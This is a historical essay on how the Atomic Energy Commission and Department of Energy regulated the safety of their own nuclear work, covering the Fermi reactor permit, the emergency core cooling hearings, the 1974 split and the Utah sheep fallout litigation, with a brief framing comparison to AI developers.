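# Self-regulation and external regulation of dangerous research: the Atomic Energy Commission, the Department of Energy and the lessons for AI developers

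## What does it mean for an agency to regulate its own dangerous work?

The United States government has built nuclear weapons since the Second World War, and for nearly all of that time the agency in charge of building them has also decided whether the work was safe. From 1947 until January 1975 that agency was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Since 1977 it has been the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the weapons plants and the national laboratories. Almost every other federal body that handles nuclear material answers to an outside regulator. Critics have argued for decades that DOE should too, and DOE's leaders have sometimes agreed. The same argument now arises over artificial intelligence, where developers largely assess the dangers of their own systems.

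Suppose the same office has to get a reactor running by spring and also review the safety analysis and decide whether the reactor may start. If it orders another month of tests on a doubtful valve, its superiors will ask about the delay, but no one will notice if the tests prevented an accident.

An agency regulates itself when it sets, checks and enforces the safety rules for its own hazardous work. Under external regulation, a separate body sets and enforces the rules, and it can inspect, penalise or stop the work. *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says that self-regulation gives the Department of Energy (DOE) a potential conflict of interest between meeting its mission and giving safety independent emphasis. The conflict comes from the organisation's duties, so it would exist even if everyone there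 were honest.

### Structural conflict, corruption and capture

Conflict of interest usually means something more personal. *Conflict of interest in government* (Fung and Thompson, 2024) describes a conflict between an official's primary interest, the public one that comes with the job, and a secondary interest that typically comes from private life. Fung and Thompson say the official acts corruptly when the secondary interest dominates. An inspector who owns shares in the plant she inspects has this kind of conflict, and she can end it by selling the shares. The office with the reactor has no private interest to give up, because both of its duties are public. Thompson's *Two Concepts of Corruption* extends the idea to whole institutions, but even there an outside benefactor gets a service in return for a benefit.

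*Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) defines capture as a regulator serving the regulated industry instead of the public. This requires an industry separate from the regulator. The AEC could be accused of something like capture in its dealings with private power companies. At the government's own plants the problem is simpler, because the regulator owns the plant.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, explains why honest officials with two public duties would keep favouring one of them. He treats Congress as a principal that gives an agency tasks and then rewards or punishes it, through budgets or hostile hearings for instance, according to what Congress can observe. If effort on one task makes the agency's other tasks harder, the agency has a reason to skimp on it. If Congress can't easily measure performance on a task, effort there brings the agency less reward than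 effort on something countable. The agency will consistently favour other goals over one that has both problems. On Biber's account, this happens even where the agency wants exactly what Congress wants, as long as Congress is unsure of that and so rewards what it can measure.

Biber's main case was the US Forest Service, but nuclear safety has both handicaps. It can slow production, and much of the harm appears decades later. In 1948 a board of mostly outside experts told the AEC that it had inherited an excellent safety record, but that deferred injury to health "was not measurable". The board also warned that continuing to dispose of waste by the same methods would lead to the gravest problems. According to *Ideas for Improving the Department of Energy's Safety Management of Nuclear Facilities* (DiNunno, 2001), the AEC made some adjustments but made no substantive effort to address the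 waste problem.

### The agencies and the companies that work for them

The Army's Manhattan Engineer District built the first atomic bombs in secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the technology a government monopoly and created the five-member AEC, which took over the weapons work in 1947. In 1954 Congress let private companies into nuclear power. The AEC then had to make weapons, promote civilian nuclear energy and protect the public from its hazards. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

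Congress split the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian licensing and safety, while the weapons programme went first to the Energy Research and Development Administration and then, in 1977, to DOE. The NRC got authority over very few of the government's own facilities. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in most American workplaces, was also largely excluded. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998) explains that both exemptions grew out of concern for national security.

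During the 1980s, revelations of contamination led Congress and the public to lose confidence in what the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002) called DOE's "self-policing". Congress had created the Safety Board in 1988 to advise on DOE's defence nuclear sites. In 2000 Congress set up the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, to run the weapons programme.

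Jones (1999), in *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, testified for GAO that DOE maintained 3,500 nuclear facilities at 34 sites in 13 states, with more than 85 million square feet of building space. They included 23 laboratories with a combined budget of about $7.5 billion a year. Defence and environmental clean-up programmes paid for four fifths of the facilities.

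DOE's own employees do very little of the hazardous work. Operating contractors, which are companies or universities, run the government's plants and laboratories. In the early decades they included DuPont, Union Carbide, Phillips Petroleum and Monsanto, and the AEC relied heavily on the safety practices that these firms brought from the chemical industry. DOE binds its contractors mainly through their contracts, which incorporate its internal directives, known as DOE orders. Since 1988 a contractor has also had to comply with DOE's safety requirements as a condition of federal indemnity, the government's promise to cover its liability for a nuclear accident. Each contractor therefore checks its own work under the supervision of DOE, which wants that work finished.

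### How the conflict can bias a decision

Bias can enter early, when an agency sets its safety standards. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, said in 1955 that the great hazard was unnecessary regulation, which might kill nuclear power at birth. The AEC made its rules for private reactors through formal rulemaking, but collected requirements for the weapons plants less formally, in a manual. DOE later issued some safety regulations after public comment but relied mostly on orders, which it can change without public comment. At the ten laboratories that do non-military science, DOE and each contractor select the applicable standards together, through the contract. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) found that DOE had never determined which commercial safety standards applied to its facilities, and so couldn't tell whether they were as safe as commercial ones.

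For each high-hazard nuclear facility, the contractor writes a "safety basis", a technical analysis that describes the work, evaluates the possible accidents and sets out the controls. The DOE programme office that reviews and approves this analysis is also responsible for the mission, whether weapons, research or clean-up. Safety specialists also work for the organisations they assess. According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2003), contractors employ about 95 per cent of the 1,400 or so safety and health staff at the science laboratories. In an earlier GAO review, *Better Oversight Needed for Safety and Health Activities at DOE's Nuclear Facilities*, auditors saw "great potential for conflict" in the way DOE organised its field offices and wanted field safety staff to report only to a safety organisation at headquarters.

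Whoever holds the data has a further advantage over those overseeing the work. DOE's field offices watch the contractors directly, but they also depend on reports that the contractors write. In 2007 DOE's internal oversight office, the Office of Health, Safety and Security, did not know how many high-hazard nuclear facilities the department had. GAO ran its own survey and counted 205, of which 31 lacked a safety basis that met requirements dating from 2001. Outside overseers can find it even harder to get information. A 2018 DOE order, since replaced, placed restrictions that GAO could not find in law on the Safety Board's access to information.

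Secrecy makes all of this harder to see. Some of it is necessary in a weapons programme, but an advisory committee that DOE appointed concluded in 1995 that the department and its predecessors had also used secrecy to shield themselves from public scrutiny. In 2008 the public generally could not read the internal oversight office's reports on safety deficiencies, because DOE worried about attacks on nuclear sites and did not want to alert contractors and programme offices to possible enforcement. These are respectable reasons, but DOE was weighing them itself even though releasing the reports could embarrass it.

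The last power is the power to stop the work. When a contractor finds a hazard that the safety basis doesn't cover, the programme office may let it depart temporarily from the safety basis so that the facility doesn't have to shut down. This can be sensible. At Los Alamos, a contractor discovered an unsafe fire door on a room that held nuclear material and kept the room empty until it had installed a new door. But DOE's guidance called for strict time limits on such measures, and GAO found that about a third of the 205 facilities did not fully follow the guidance. The internal oversight office had no role in deciding whether to allow these departures.

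This shows where a wrong decision could pass without anyone outside the project having to agree, but it doesn't establish that any given decision was wrong.

### What the operators know

The people who do dangerous work usually understand its hazards best. The AEC's first reviewers of private reactors had learned their work mostly in the weapons and naval reactor programmes. Carrigan and Poole list shared information and less duplication among the benefits of combining missions in one agency, and unclear goals as a drawback. DOE reasoned similarly in 1999 when it withdrew its independent safety representatives from its sites, judging them redundant and less effective than the programme offices' own staff.

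Operators could also point to a good safety record. In 1987 the National Academy of Sciences wrote that the contractors running DOE's production reactors had "excellent records of safe operation", a passage that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998) repeated to Congress. According to the Academy, their record on working days lost to injury was at least ten times better than that of American industry as a whole. This is strong evidence about accidents on the job but little evidence about waste leaking into the ground. Biber's argument would lead us to expect this pattern, because lost days are easy to count.

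Joseph DiNunno, an engineer who sat on the Safety Board, made the operators' case. He held that the managers who plan and carry out the work must bear primary responsibility for safety, and that Congress and the public would no longer let them proceed without independent oversight. DiNunno (1995), in *Statement by Joseph J. DiNunno*, accepted that DOE no longer had a reason in principle to regulate itself, except at certain weapons facilities. He doubted that outside regulation would be much safer than a well-run internal programme monitored by the Safety Board, and he thought the cost might decide the question.

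### From internal checks to licensing

Self-regulation and external regulation are the ends of a scale, and DOE's facilities have had checks of several strengths at once.

| Check | Who carries it out | Power over the work |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor self-assessment | The company or university running the site | Corrects and reports its own faults |
| Programme office oversight | DOE officials responsible for the mission | Approves the safety basis and directs the contractor |
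| Independent internal oversight | A DOE safety office outside the programme offices | Inspects sites and can fine contractors; disputes with programme offices over corrective action can go to the department's leaders |
| Advisory oversight | The Safety Board, at defence nuclear sites | Investigates and recommends; cannot order or fine |
| External regulation | The NRC and OSHA, at a few DOE sites | Sets rules, inspects and penalises; the NRC also licenses |

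The part of Biber's scale outside the agency runs from the "agency as lobbyist", whose comments have little or no legal force, to the "agency as regulator", which can block another agency's decision. He expects stronger powers to improve compliance with the neglected goal, but also to lead to more litigation and take more time from whoever must enforce the ruling.

The degree of self-regulation also varies by subject. After a lawsuit in 1984, DOE lost most of its freedom to regulate its own pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency and the states now oversee most of its releases and clean-up. An agency can also give up self-regulation and still own the laboratory. NASA owns the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, where the contractor holds its safety licences from outside regulators.

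To judge whether an overseer is any good, GAO uses five criteria, which its 2008 report defines as follows:

- **Independence:** the overseer is "structurally distinct and separate" from DOE's programme offices, so that managers cannot interfere and mission goals do not compete with safety.
- **Technical expertise:** it has enough staff with the skill to make sound safety assessments.
- **Ability to perform reviews and require that findings be addressed:** it knows the facilities through periodic reviews and has the authority to make programme offices act on what it finds.
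- **Enforcement authority:** it has enough power to achieve compliance with nuclear safety requirements.
- **Public access:** it opens its reports to the people most affected by the facilities.

GAO, which had argued for stronger independent oversight since 1977, drew these five criteria from its reviews of DOE and from talks with nuclear safety experts. The criteria describe how an oversight body should be set up, and GAO did not test them against accident rates. In 2008, GAO applied them to DOE's internal oversight office and found that it fell short on all five. DOE called the draft report fundamentally flawed and said that GAO had judged the office against a preconceived opinion of what the office should do.

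The list goes back to GAO's *Key Elements of Effective Independent Oversight of DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1987), testimony on a bill to create an outside safety board. In that version GAO asked that the board have "clear authority to force DOE to comply" with its recommendations. Congress created the Safety Board the following year but did not give it that authority.

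## Why was the Atomic Energy Commission split in 1974?

The AEC's conflict of interest dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which made the agency responsible for both promoting and regulating private nuclear power, in addition to its weapons work. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) reports that the AEC devoted most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion rather than regulation.

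According to Walker's short history, officials saw promoting civilian nuclear power as urgent because they feared that the Soviet Union would get ahead in it and wanted to show that the atom had constructive uses. Forecasts in the early 1950s showed no immediate need for nuclear plants. Utilities were interested but wary, since the plants would at first cost much more to build and run than coal or oil plants. So in January 1955 the AEC announced its Power Demonstration Reactor Program, offering to do research for the companies in its own laboratories, subsidise some of their own research, and waive its charges for the loan of nuclear fuel for seven years.

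The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each house of Congress, oversaw the AEC and handled all legislation on atomic energy. Its Democratic majority thought the AEC was moving too slowly. In 1956 two of its members, Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, introduced a bill ordering the AEC to build six pilot plants itself, but it narrowly failed. This is close to the situation Biber describes, because Congress could count reactors but had no comparable way to count the accidents that careful regulation had prevented.

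### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie and within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was to be a fast breeder reactor cooled by liquid sodium. A breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes.

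Engineers had little experience with breeders, and in November 1955 the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test. The scientists knew the fuel might melt and had planned a quick shutdown, but the operator misunderstood a signal and used the slower of two shutdown methods. The incident took about two seconds. Earlier experiments had shown that under some conditions this reactor had a "positive temperature coefficient", meaning the nuclear reaction speeds up as the core gets hotter. Designers want the reaction to slow down as the core heats up, because the reactor then partly regulates itself.

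The AEC sent the application to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) uses the AEC's own records to reconstruct what happened next. On 6 June 1956 the committee wrote that it knew of no facts showing the reactor to be unsafe for the site, but it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the plant could run there without hazard to the public. It asked for experiments to explain the temperature coefficient and for evidence that the containment building would survive a meltdown. It also wanted the AEC to continue with a larger experimental breeder, the only planned reactor close enough to the company's design to serve as a prototype. The committee couldn't say whether the answers would arrive before the company's planned start in 1959 or 1960, even if the AEC sped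 up its research.

Some members were more doubtful than others. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who headed the subcommittee on fast reactors, told AEC officials that his own confidence was "about 95%" and that some colleagues' was "as low as 50%". The lack of a prototype worried him most. He wrote that new technologies always produced surprises, often in apparently trivial details. Brooks thought the advisers should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the AEC to decide how much risk the programme was worth. That division of labour was sensible, except that the commissioners who would weigh the risk also sponsored the programme.

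The dispute became public by accident. On 28 June the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee accused the company of having no intention of building its reactor soon. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, replied that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to attend the ceremony, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the advisers' conclusions aloud to the same committee to support a request for more research money. He then went to Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee. Anderson later wrote that Murray believed the AEC meant to ignore the warning.

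When Anderson asked for the letter, the AEC sent it on the understanding that his committee would keep it "administratively confidential", and the committee sent it back. The AEC refused outright to give it to the governor of Michigan. Its officials argued that companies and advisers would be less frank if they expected publication, and that the letter would mislead anyone who hadn't followed the technical discussions. These arguments have some force, but withholding the letter kept the people who would live near the reactor from learning what the government's experts thought of the reactor. The AEC released the letter on 9 October, two months after it had granted the permit.

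Under the 1954 Act, a company needed a construction permit first and an operating licence later. Harold Price, whose division handled licensing and was also responsible for encouraging the industry, recommended granting the permit. By then the company had promised to run many of the tests the advisers wanted, and Price's staff expected the tests to settle the open questions in time. On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. Commissioner Harold Vance said, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do." He thought the chances of solving the problems were very good and that waiting for proof might delay an important programme. At his urging, the commissioners stressed that the permit was "conditional". Murray asked them to mention the split vote in the press release, but they declined.

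Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo challenged the permit. Their motives were mixed. It was an election year, the unions generally favoured public over private power, and Anderson himself had suggested that the car workers' union intervene. But the proceedings showed how awkward the AEC's position was. Midway through its hearing on whether the reactor was safe enough to build, the AEC announced a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million worth of research, consulting and training. The unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, called the AEC's double role "an invitation to schizophrenia". The Joint Committee refused to authorise the contract's funding. The AEC upheld its own permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959, and construction continued throughout.

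In June 1960 a federal appeals court declared the permit illegal by two votes to one, because the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before allowing construction as before allowing operation. The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 12 June 1961 by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure, and that engineers might solve outstanding problems while building the plant. The Court did not decide whether the reactor was safe, since the law left that to the AEC.

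The sharpest disagreement was about money. The unions had argued that once investors had spent a fortune on a reactor, the pressure to let it run would be irresistible. The commissioners called the idea "quite absurd", because the company had knowingly accepted the financial risk. Justice William Douglas agreed with the unions, writing in dissent that after the spending "the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

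The reactor first ran in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and part of the fuel melted. Brooks had predicted surprises of this kind. But no one was hurt and no dangerous amount of radiation escaped, which is roughly what Price's staff had expected of the containment.

### Did promotion distort the decision?

The AEC had a reasonable defence. It had not allowed anyone to operate the reactor, and it had told the company in writing that it might never receive a licence. A week after the vote, Rogers McCullough, the chairman of the advisory committee, told his colleagues that the commissioners had not gone against their advice and called the result "temporarily a happy solution". The AEC had also used the same procedure for two earlier reactors of a better-understood type, and nobody had objected. Its loudest critics in Congress also favoured promoting nuclear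 power, since they wanted more reactors sooner and wanted the government to build them.

Mazuzan and Walker nevertheless conclude that the AEC's conduct suggested an agency "overzealous in pursuing its promotional functions". They cite its handling of the advisers' letter, the timing of the contract and the long delays while construction went ahead, and they trace the beginning of its credibility problem largely to this case. Walker's more precise diagnosis is that the AEC took safety seriously, with early rules that reflected the best scientific judgement available, but saw growth as a more immediate concern, though not a more important one. Officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors.

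Both historians had free access to the records, and they report a good deal in the AEC's favour, though they worked for the NRC, which the split created, and might have been expected to be hard on the AEC. I find their verdict persuasive partly because it is limited. The Fermi case shows commissioners resolving an honest uncertainty in favour of the programme they were responsible for, not approving a reactor they believed to be dangerous.

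### Repairs inside the agency

Within days of the permit, Anderson and Holifield were calling for one agency to promote nuclear power and another to regulate it. The AEC's general counsel, William Mitchell, and Price wrote the case against a split. They argued that good engineers would not want to work for a body that only regulated. Regulators in a separate agency would also understand the technology less well, because they would lose daily contact with the physicists, chemists and metallurgists in the AEC's other divisions. Finally, a single body had to weigh the benefits of the new industry against its hazards. Strauss summed this up for Anderson as a need for "singleness of administration".

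The case for keeping regulation and promotion in one agency also had support outside the Commission. The Joint Committee's staff studied the question and concluded in 1957 that separating the two was inadvisable for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit.

Anderson settled for three smaller reforms: a legal basis for the advisory committee, mandatory publication of its reports on licensing cases, and a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three. Price thought that his staff would write less candidly for publication and that compulsory hearings would waste time. But Anderson attached the reforms to a bill that the AEC and the industry badly wanted. It became the Price-Anderson Act of August 1957, which added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million of accident insurance that private insurers would offer for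 each reactor. At least one manufacturer had threatened to stop work without such a law. The most important safety reform of the decade therefore passed as an amendment to a measure whose motive Walker describes as largely promotional.

The AEC's next reform came in March 1961, when the head of regulation began reporting directly to the five commissioners. Mitchell and Price had earlier considered this arrangement and decided against it because it would duplicate administrative work. Price became director of regulation and no longer answered to the general manager, who ran the weapons and reactor development programmes. After that, an official trying to get reactors built could not overrule the licensing staff.

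Critics still had two good objections. The same five commissioners headed both halves and still answered to a Joint Committee that wanted more reactors, and the regulators depended on others for their facts. Mazuzan and Walker note that in 1956 Price's division had no research capability of its own and got most of its information from the company, the outside advisers and the AEC's reactor developers. The 1961 reform changed whom the regulators reported to but left the laboratories and the research money with the developers.

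### The hearings on emergency core cooling

That arrangement mattered more as reactors grew. In the mid-1960s utilities began ordering much larger plants, nearly all of them cooled by ordinary water. If a large pipe broke in such a plant, the water would escape and the chain reaction would stop, but the radioactive material in the fuel would keep giving off heat. Without cooling, the fuel could melt. A small reactor's containment building would probably contain a meltdown, but by 1967 the AEC's experts were no longer sure that a large reactor's would. Safety therefore came to depend on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with fresh water after a break.

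Nobody had tested such a system at full scale. The manufacturers and the AEC relied on computer calculations, backed by small experiments. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's Idaho site ran some of these experiments with a small, electrically heated model of a core. They let the water escape through a break and then injected the emergency supply. Steam pressure kept the new water out of the core, and about nine tenths of it flowed out through the same break. The AEC pointed out, correctly, that the apparatus differed from a real reactor in important ways. But the calculations had not predicted the result, which gave people a reason to doubt them.

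In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules requiring a plant's owner to show by calculation that the metal tubes holding the fuel would stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit. Opponents of individual plants began contesting the rules in one licensing case after another, so the AEC decided to settle the matter in a single national hearing. The hearing ran from 27 January 1972 to 25 July 1973, and Alice Buck, a historian at the Department of Energy, counts six months of sessions. A coalition of citizens' groups took part, with technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Daniel Ford, a member of the Union, questioned the witnesses for weeks.

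The most damaging evidence came from the AEC's own laboratories and staff. Researchers at Idaho and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory testified that they didn't think the calculations were good enough to support the interim criteria. Internal memoranda showed that some of the AEC's regulatory staff had said much the same before the criteria came out. The AEC had told the public none of this and had presented the criteria as adequate.

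The hearings also drew attention to the research budget, which Milton Shaw controlled as head of the AEC's reactor development division. His main task was to build a commercial breeder reactor, which President Nixon had made a national priority. Shaw thought that water-cooled reactors were a mature technology and that their manufacturers should pay for any further safety work. The regulators could ask him for experiments but could not order them. Meanwhile, a test reactor in Idaho, designed to study what happens when a core loses its coolant, fell years behind schedule. At a meeting on reactor safety research, recorded in an undated document held by the NRC, one participant was asked where the programme was deficient and replied that work on emergency cooling had not gone fast enough.

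I think this is a clearer example of structural conflict than the Fermi reactor, because no one had to overrule the safety experts. Shaw had a deadline for one kind of reactor and also decided what research to fund on another kind, and years later the regulators lacked the data they needed. He may well have sincerely believed that the work was unnecessary.

The cooling systems might still have worked. When the Idaho test reactor finally ran its loss-of-coolant experiments, from the end of 1978, the emergency water reached the core and the fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. But the critics had been right that the AEC didn't know this when it licensed the plants.

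The AEC responded before it was split. In 1973 its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research out of Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned. At the end of the year the AEC issued final rules that lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees and tightened other requirements.

### Two reasons for one law

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. It abolished the AEC and replaced it with the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Both began work on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission*, an official history of the break-up (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). ERDA took over the AEC's laboratories, weapons plants and reactor development programme, along with energy research from the Interior Department and other agencies. The NRC got its own office of safety research, so that its staff would no longer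 have to ask a reactor developer for experiments.

The research agency was to be much larger than the NRC. A budget office memorandum to Ford, in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), estimated that in the first year the research agency would have about $4.2 billion and 7,124 employees, and the NRC about $140 million and 1,900 employees.

The NRC (2014) explains the split as a matter of trust, writing that "by separating the regulator from the promoter," the United States "led the way in ensuring credible oversight". There is plenty of evidence that trust in the AEC had collapsed. Besides the cooling hearings, it had faced a long public argument over fallout from weapons tests, and in 1971 a federal court ruled that its licensing procedures did not comply with the new environmental law. The Senate Committee on Government Operations, whose witnesses included Ford of the Union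 of Concerned Scientists, described the separation in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) as a response to "growing criticism that there is a basic conflict" between regulating the industry and promoting it. The committee also worried about theft. Private companies were authorized to hold about a million pounds of plutonium and enriched uranium, roughly half of it suitable for bombs, and the senators wanted a regulator that would concentrate on guarding it.

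But the same committee's account of the bill's origins is mostly about energy. Nixon's first reorganisation plan, in 1971, would have given a new Department of Natural Resources control over policy and funding for the AEC's research, but kept promotion and regulation together in the AEC. He proposed a separate regulator only in June 1973, as part of a plan to combine nuclear and other energy research in one agency. Energy shortages worsened rapidly that autumn, after Arab producers cut off oil to the United States. In November Nixon asked Congress to create the research agency without waiting for the rest of his plan, giving national self-sufficiency in energy as his reason. The memorandum to Ford likewise put the consolidation of research first among the bill's purposes and the separation of regulation from promotion second, as "a reform long sought by many groups".

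Holifield, who sponsored the House bill in 1974, had promised in 1956 to introduce legislation separating the AEC's functions. For eighteen years complaints about the conflict had produced only partial reforms, so distrust alone cannot explain why Congress acted when it did. The oil crisis explains the timing much better, but not the form of the law. The 1971 plan would have reorganised energy research and left the AEC's regulators where they were. By 1973 that was much harder to defend, because the new research agency would have been both promoting and licensing nuclear power at the height of the cooling hearings. I think Congress passed the bill because of the energy shortage, and separated the regulators because the AEC had lost credibility. Without an energy crisis, the government might have gone on reforming the AEC from the inside for some years.

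### What the Act left alone

The AEC had never needed a licence for its own reactors and plants. The 1954 Act exempted them, including the ones that contractors ran on its behalf, and in 1974 Congress passed the exemption on to the new research agency. Section 202 of the Energy Reorganization Act listed the exceptions. The NRC would license the following government facilities:

- demonstration breeder reactors, when they supplied power to an electric utility or served to show that the design was fit for commercial use;
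- other new demonstration reactors used in the same ways;
- facilities used mainly to store high-level radioactive waste from licensed activities, such as commercial power plants;
- facilities built for the long-term storage of the government's own high-level waste, unless they were part of research and development.

Everything else stayed outside the licensing system, including the reactors that made plutonium for weapons, the factories that turned it into bomb parts, and the research reactors at the national laboratories.

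GAO's explanation, national security, makes sense for the weapons plants, where an outside inspector would have needed access to closely guarded secrets. It is much less convincing for a place like Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which the AEC set up exclusively for peaceful research.

I suspect the nature of the controversy mattered as much. The Senate committee described a conflict between regulating the nuclear power industry and promoting it, which people had been fighting about since 1956. A private reactor needed a permit, which opponents could contest. The unions could demand a hearing on the Fermi reactor, and the Union of Concerned Scientists could cross-examine the AEC's researchers about emergency cooling. Nobody could do the same for a plutonium reactor at the Hanford site in Washington State, because the AEC never had to apply for permission to run it. The exceptions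 in section 202 fit this pattern, since three of the four concern facilities tied to commercial power.

Most of the workforce was also in the exempt part. In 1969 the AEC had about 7,200 employees, while its contractors employed about 125,000, many of them at the weapons plants and laboratories.

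## What happened when the agencies judged the dangers of their own experiments?

Outside regulators had no more say over the government's nuclear experiments than over its weapons plants. When an experiment seemed to have hurt someone, the agency that ran it usually chose the investigators and held most of the evidence. In a few cases, courts, Congress or outside scientists later obtained enough of that evidence to compare what the agency knew with what it told people.

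### Fallout and the Utah sheep

Between 17 March and 4 June 1953 the AEC exploded eleven nuclear devices at its test site northwest of Las Vegas. Two of them, Nancy and Harry, dropped much of their fallout on rangeland where 11,710 sheep were grazing. *Bulloch v. United States* (Christensen, 1982), a federal court ruling in Utah, put the deaths that spring and summer at 1,420 ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs. Surviving sheep had burns much like those on cattle near the first atomic explosion in 1945 and on horses near the Nevada site, according to the Utah State Archives' *Downwind in Utah* (2015).

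The first government veterinarians arrived in June, after the ranchers had disposed of the carcasses, so they examined surviving animals. Two of the veterinarians, Robert Veenstra of the Army and Robert Thompsett, who ran an animal hospital for the AEC at Los Alamos, concluded that radiation had contributed to the deaths. The AEC then commissioned more research, mostly at its own laboratories. In January 1954 it announced that radioactivity was not responsible. Two other federal agencies agreed, but Utah's health department reviewed the AEC's report without endorsing it.

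The ranchers sued. In his first ruling in *Bulloch v. United States* (1956), Judge Sherman Christensen found that the AEC had given the herders no warning and had not tried to find out where the sheep were. He held that the government could be liable for that kind of negligence. But the ranchers lost on the question of cause. Government experts testified that the sheep could not have received enough radiation to hurt them, and blamed cold weather, poor feed and disease. Two of the three veterinarians who had suspected radiation seemed to have changed their minds.

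The ranchers' lawyer told the judge that the AEC had coerced witnesses. The judge found this very hard to believe. He reasoned that investigators who thought fallout had killed sheep would also have known that people in the same area were in danger, and he could not imagine them hiding it.

In 1979, congressional hearings on fallout and human health turned up documents that the ranchers had never seen. The ranchers went back to court, and in 1982 the same judge ruled that the government had deceived him.

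The most striking evidence was how closely the Utah lambs resembled lambs from an AEC experiment at Hanford. General Electric had been feeding radioactive iodine to sheep there for the AEC, and by 1952 a researcher at the site, Leo Bustad, had recorded its effects on unborn lambs. Of nine lambs born to one group of ewes, four were stillborn and the other five weighed about half as much as normal lambs. The mothers gave too little milk. In June 1953 a Public Health Service veterinarian reported that most of the Utah lambs were born dead, at about half the normal size, to ewes with little or no milk.

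The AEC had Bustad's results, but neither the ranchers nor the court heard about them at the trial. The material the AEC released mentioned them only in footnotes, alongside a statement that the Utah sheep showed none of the damage seen in the experiments. Bustad later explained that the AEC had asked him to address only premature births. About 20 of the dead Utah lambs were premature, and more than 2,300 were full-term.

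AEC officials had also been selective in reporting the dose. A staff report in November 1953 put the sheep's exposure at no more than 5 roentgens, though other figures in the same report implied 30 to 100. It gave the radiation readings from the animals' backs without mentioning that they were taken 26 days after the exposure, when most of the radioactivity would have decayed.

Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian who helped prepare the government's defence, contacted two of the witnesses, Veenstra and Thompsett. He wrote to Veenstra that he hoped to avoid going into the case "divided within our own Corps", and then visited him for three hours. He sent Thompsett a "model letter" withdrawing Thompsett's original opinion, and Thompsett signed it with minor changes. When the ranchers' lawyers asked whether anyone in the investigation had disagreed with the AEC's report, government lawyers replied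 that they knew of no one who "now disagrees". Christensen found this answer intentionally evasive and untrue.

None of this proves that fallout killed the sheep. The Hanford ewes had eaten measured doses of iodine for months, but nobody knew how much the Utah ewes had swallowed. By 1982 two scientists had recalculated the doses and broadly supported the government, while a third, the former AEC analyst Harold Knapp, concluded that fallout had clearly played a part. The judge left the question for a new trial.

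He thought the officials had wanted only to protect the weapons tests from interference. He found no conspiracy in high places, no corruption in the ordinary sense and "no motive for personal gain". The conflict of interest was structural, but it still led people to mislead a court. The AEC had resolved doubts about the Fermi reactor in favour of its own programme, and in Utah some officials went further by hiding the doubts from everyone else.

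The ranchers never got their new trial. A panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit reversed the decision in 1983, and the full court also sided with the government in *Bulloch v. United States* (1985). The judges defined fraud on the court narrowly, as an attack on the judicial process, such as bribing a judge. False statements by one party to another did not qualify. The 1982 findings therefore have no legal force, although the letters and the lamb study are real. When Congress drew up a compensation law for people harmed by fallout, a House committee removed the ranchers from it. The bill's sponsor, Wayne Owens, said that Congress simply didn't want to deal with the sheep, according to Deseret News' *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (1990).

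People who lived downwind did no better in court. In *Allen v. United States*, nearly 1,200 plaintiffs alleged some 500 deaths and injuries. A trial judge ruled for ten of the first 24 claimants, but in 1987 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit threw out those awards. The law protects the government from suits over policy choices, and the court counted the safety arrangements for the tests among them. The best estimate of the harm came in 1997 from the National Cancer Institute, which had no part in the tests. It estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests might cause between 10,000 and 75,000 thyroid cancers across the country, though most people survive that disease.

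### Experiments on hospital patients

The AEC at least published a report on the sheep. It kept some of its research on people secret for decades.

Workers who made bombs could breathe in plutonium, and the Manhattan Project's doctors wanted to tell from a worker's urine how much remained in the body. To learn how, they and colleagues at several hospitals injected eighteen patients with plutonium between April 1945 and July 1947. The patients could expect no medical benefit. The AEC took over the programme and its records in January 1947.

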